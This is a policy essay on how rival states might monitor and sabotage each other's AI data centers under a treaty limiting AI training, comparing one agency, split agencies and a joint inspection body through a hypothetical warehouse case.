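Suppose North knows that South enters its networks ten times to monitor for every time it prepares an attack. All the attack preparations look threatening when North finds them, and so do eight of every ten monitoring intrusions. One in nine threatening intrusions, or about 11 percent, is therefore preparation for an attack. If a successful attack would do North 100 units of harm, ignoring a threatening intrusion carries an expected harm of 11 units. Expelling the intruder and suspending inspections does only 5 units of harm, so North does that, although it thinks South was probably just monitoring. South would need about 24 monitoring intrusions for every attack preparation before ignoring a threatening one became North's better choice, and North is unlikely to find the extra intrusions reassuring.

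Vaynman saw a similar danger in networked factories that use 3D printers. A state that could break into them might be more confident of catching cheating, and so more willing to sign an agreement without inspections. But the other state might refuse to negotiate for fear that monitoring would lead to attacks. Data centers are also networked, and more valuable, so this fear should apply to them at least as strongly.

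#### Inspections and target lists

Inspections raise the transparency-security trade-off again, since inspectors may need to see a data center's power supply, cooling and network connections, which a saboteur would also want to study. Vaynman writes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted. They could tolerate it partly because each had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a few extra details about a missile base would not have made a successful first strike possible. A country with only a few large AI data centers could lose much more from one well-informed attack.

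Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector, which might help because a machine can erase its memory. IFP describes a system that would answer a narrow question, such as whether the agreement had been breached, and then delete everything else. But the inspected country would have to believe that the system worked this way. Vaynman doubted that the United States could convince a rival that an American AI tool was limited, or that Washington would believe a rival's assurances. She thought the two sides might trust a tool they had developed together from the beginning.

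Joint development creates a conflict of interest for intelligence agencies that take part. An agency that finds a flaw in a shared monitoring device should report it, which makes the device safer for everyone, but an agency that also conducts sabotage has a reason to keep quiet and exploit it. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Whether or not the speculation is true, it would make Chinese engineers wary of the agency's advice on a security chip.

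#### Keeping both missions

It is easier to prove that a missile has been destroyed than that a cyber unit has been converted. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could watch a missile burn or explode. If South announced that its AI sabotage unit now did only monitoring, North could not see whether the unit had given up its access or kept copies of its tools. Buchanan's account is slightly reassuring, because it describes these capabilities as slow to prepare and hard to redirect at a new target. A unit that really stopped attack work would gradually lose its ability to do it, though North could not observe the loss.

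The governments may not want to give up sabotage anyway, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues explicitly allows it. Article XII lets a country take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips or destroying them by military force. The country is supposed to try measures such as sanctions first, unless there is no time. It also has to explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, though it may delay the explanation for security reasons. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the agreement's Executive Council reviews it.

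Scher and colleagues reasonably say that many agreements leave such threats unspoken, and that stating them allows negotiators to set limits. But the United States and China would receive every inspection result unfiltered, and could also use those results to choose targets. The draft cites UNSCOM and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent for Protective Actions, but that episode gives governments a reason to refuse inspectors.

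Someone can doubt that the threat of sabotage will prevent a race and still want it available to enforce an agreement, so the dispute over MAIM is not simply between people who accept sabotage and people who reject it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a critique of MAIM by David Abecassis of MIRI, who also worked on the draft with the Protective Actions. Hendrycks and Khoja quote his worry that sabotage would not hurt a determined rival enough to deter it.

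### Three arrangements and one warehouse

A government could assign both monitoring and sabotage to one agency, split them between two agencies that share intelligence, or leave inspections to a joint technical body. A hypothetical case shows how each option would work.

Suppose two countries, North and South, have agreed to limit AI training. South's satellites photograph new power equipment, enough for 10 megawatts, at a warehouse in one of North's ports. Sales records suggest that a local company bought about 10,000 AI chips. North says the warehouse stores frozen fish, which would also explain the electricity and the heat. South's hackers then enter the warehouse's network and copy what looks like the schedule for a 117-day training run, now on day 30. The schedule may be genuine, or it may be a trap, since counterintelligence services sometimes mislead spies. IFP recommends that American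 agencies mislead people trying to steal from AI companies in the same way.

| | One agency with both missions | Separate agencies sharing intelligence | Joint technical body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence | One director sees everything | Monitors see the photographs and sales records, and the schedule if the cyber unit shares it | Both countries see what South submits and what the inspectors find |
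| Who may act | The agency, on its government's order | The cyber unit, on its government's order | The body may inspect; governments decide on penalties |
| What North can confirm | That South entered its network, if it finds the intrusion | The same, plus whatever the monitors show it | The inspectors' equipment and findings |

#### One agency

The combined agency is fastest because the people who copied the schedule already have access to the warehouse and might be able to stop the run that night. Speed would matter much more if the run were due to finish tomorrow, but with 87 days left, South does not need to move so quickly.

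The director has all the information but also a conflict of interest, because a genuine schedule would be a remarkable achievement for the agency's hackers, while a fake one would mean North had fooled them. Nobody outside the agency is well placed to check. The agency also cannot show North the schedule without revealing that it broke in, so North may hear only a vague accusation. If North's engineers find the intrusion first, they will see that an organization that openly prepares sabotage has been inside a building full of expensive equipment. South can say it was only observing, but North has no particular reason to believe that.

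#### Separate agencies

With two agencies, South at least gets a second opinion. The monitors might know that a fish warehouse of that size could easily use 10 megawatts, or notice that the schedule uses the wrong name for a chip. Their leaders would not be embarrassed if the intrusion turned out to be a mistake. South's government could hear from the monitors before deciding whether to let the cyber unit act.

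The cyber unit might withhold the schedule to protect its access, leaving the monitors to judge the case from photographs. Or the monitors might give the cyber unit floor plans from earlier inspections, which would help it plan an attack. South could ban the monitors from sharing such information with the cyber unit while still requiring the unit to pass on evidence of violations. This rule would be useful even if North never believed in it, because it would reduce the temptation to use inspections as reconnaissance.

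But North would still see two parts of the same government. It could not check what they told each other, and South could merge them at any time, as the United States merged its treaty inspectors with weapons specialists in 1998.

#### A joint technical body

North can confirm the most through a joint body. South submits the photographs and sales records, keeps the schedule to itself and asks for an inspection. Inspectors approved by both governments open the warehouse and check whether it holds computer chips or fish. If they need equipment to examine the chips, they use devices that both countries have tested. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Each bloc could also build the protective cases for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make the cases hard to open.

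The body would still need national agencies to tell it where to look. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has used government intelligence this way. It sought a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium work after receiving such intelligence. The arrangement lets a national agency contribute what it has learned without doing the inspection itself.

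It is also the easiest arrangement for North to obstruct. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, North could veto the inspection if it sat on the Executive Council, or delete files during the 24 hours before it had to admit the inspectors. Moving 10,000 chips would be harder, especially since the draft lets foreign officials watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, so South might learn that the chips existed but not what they had been used to train.

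If the inspectors find chips, the Executive Council can demand that North give up the hardware. The draft also allows monitoring equipment that can shut down chips remotely, which would be one form of the joint off-switch that Hendrycks and colleagues mention. Both countries would then have agreed to disruption in advance. The switch would also be a new target, because anyone who secretly gained control of it could disable a rival's chips without using force or breaking into each data center.

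Even with the joint body, South would still have its cyber unit and could sabotage the warehouse on its own, and North would know this. The inspectors could prove that they had not helped only if their findings were kept from the people planning attacks. The draft's unfiltered sharing makes that impossible to guarantee.

A workable compromise would probably divide the sabotage unit's staff by skill. Analysts who locate and study AI projects could move to a national monitoring agency, and some of the hackers could test equipment for the joint body while engineers from both countries watch. Using hackers this way might still be awkward, because Aarne and Petrie want background checks on workers who make the security devices, partly to find ties to intelligence agencies. The hackers with access to North's networks would be the hardest to place. Their access, which would be most useful to South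 in a crisis, would alarm North most the rest of the time. They would also have little to lose if the agreement failed.
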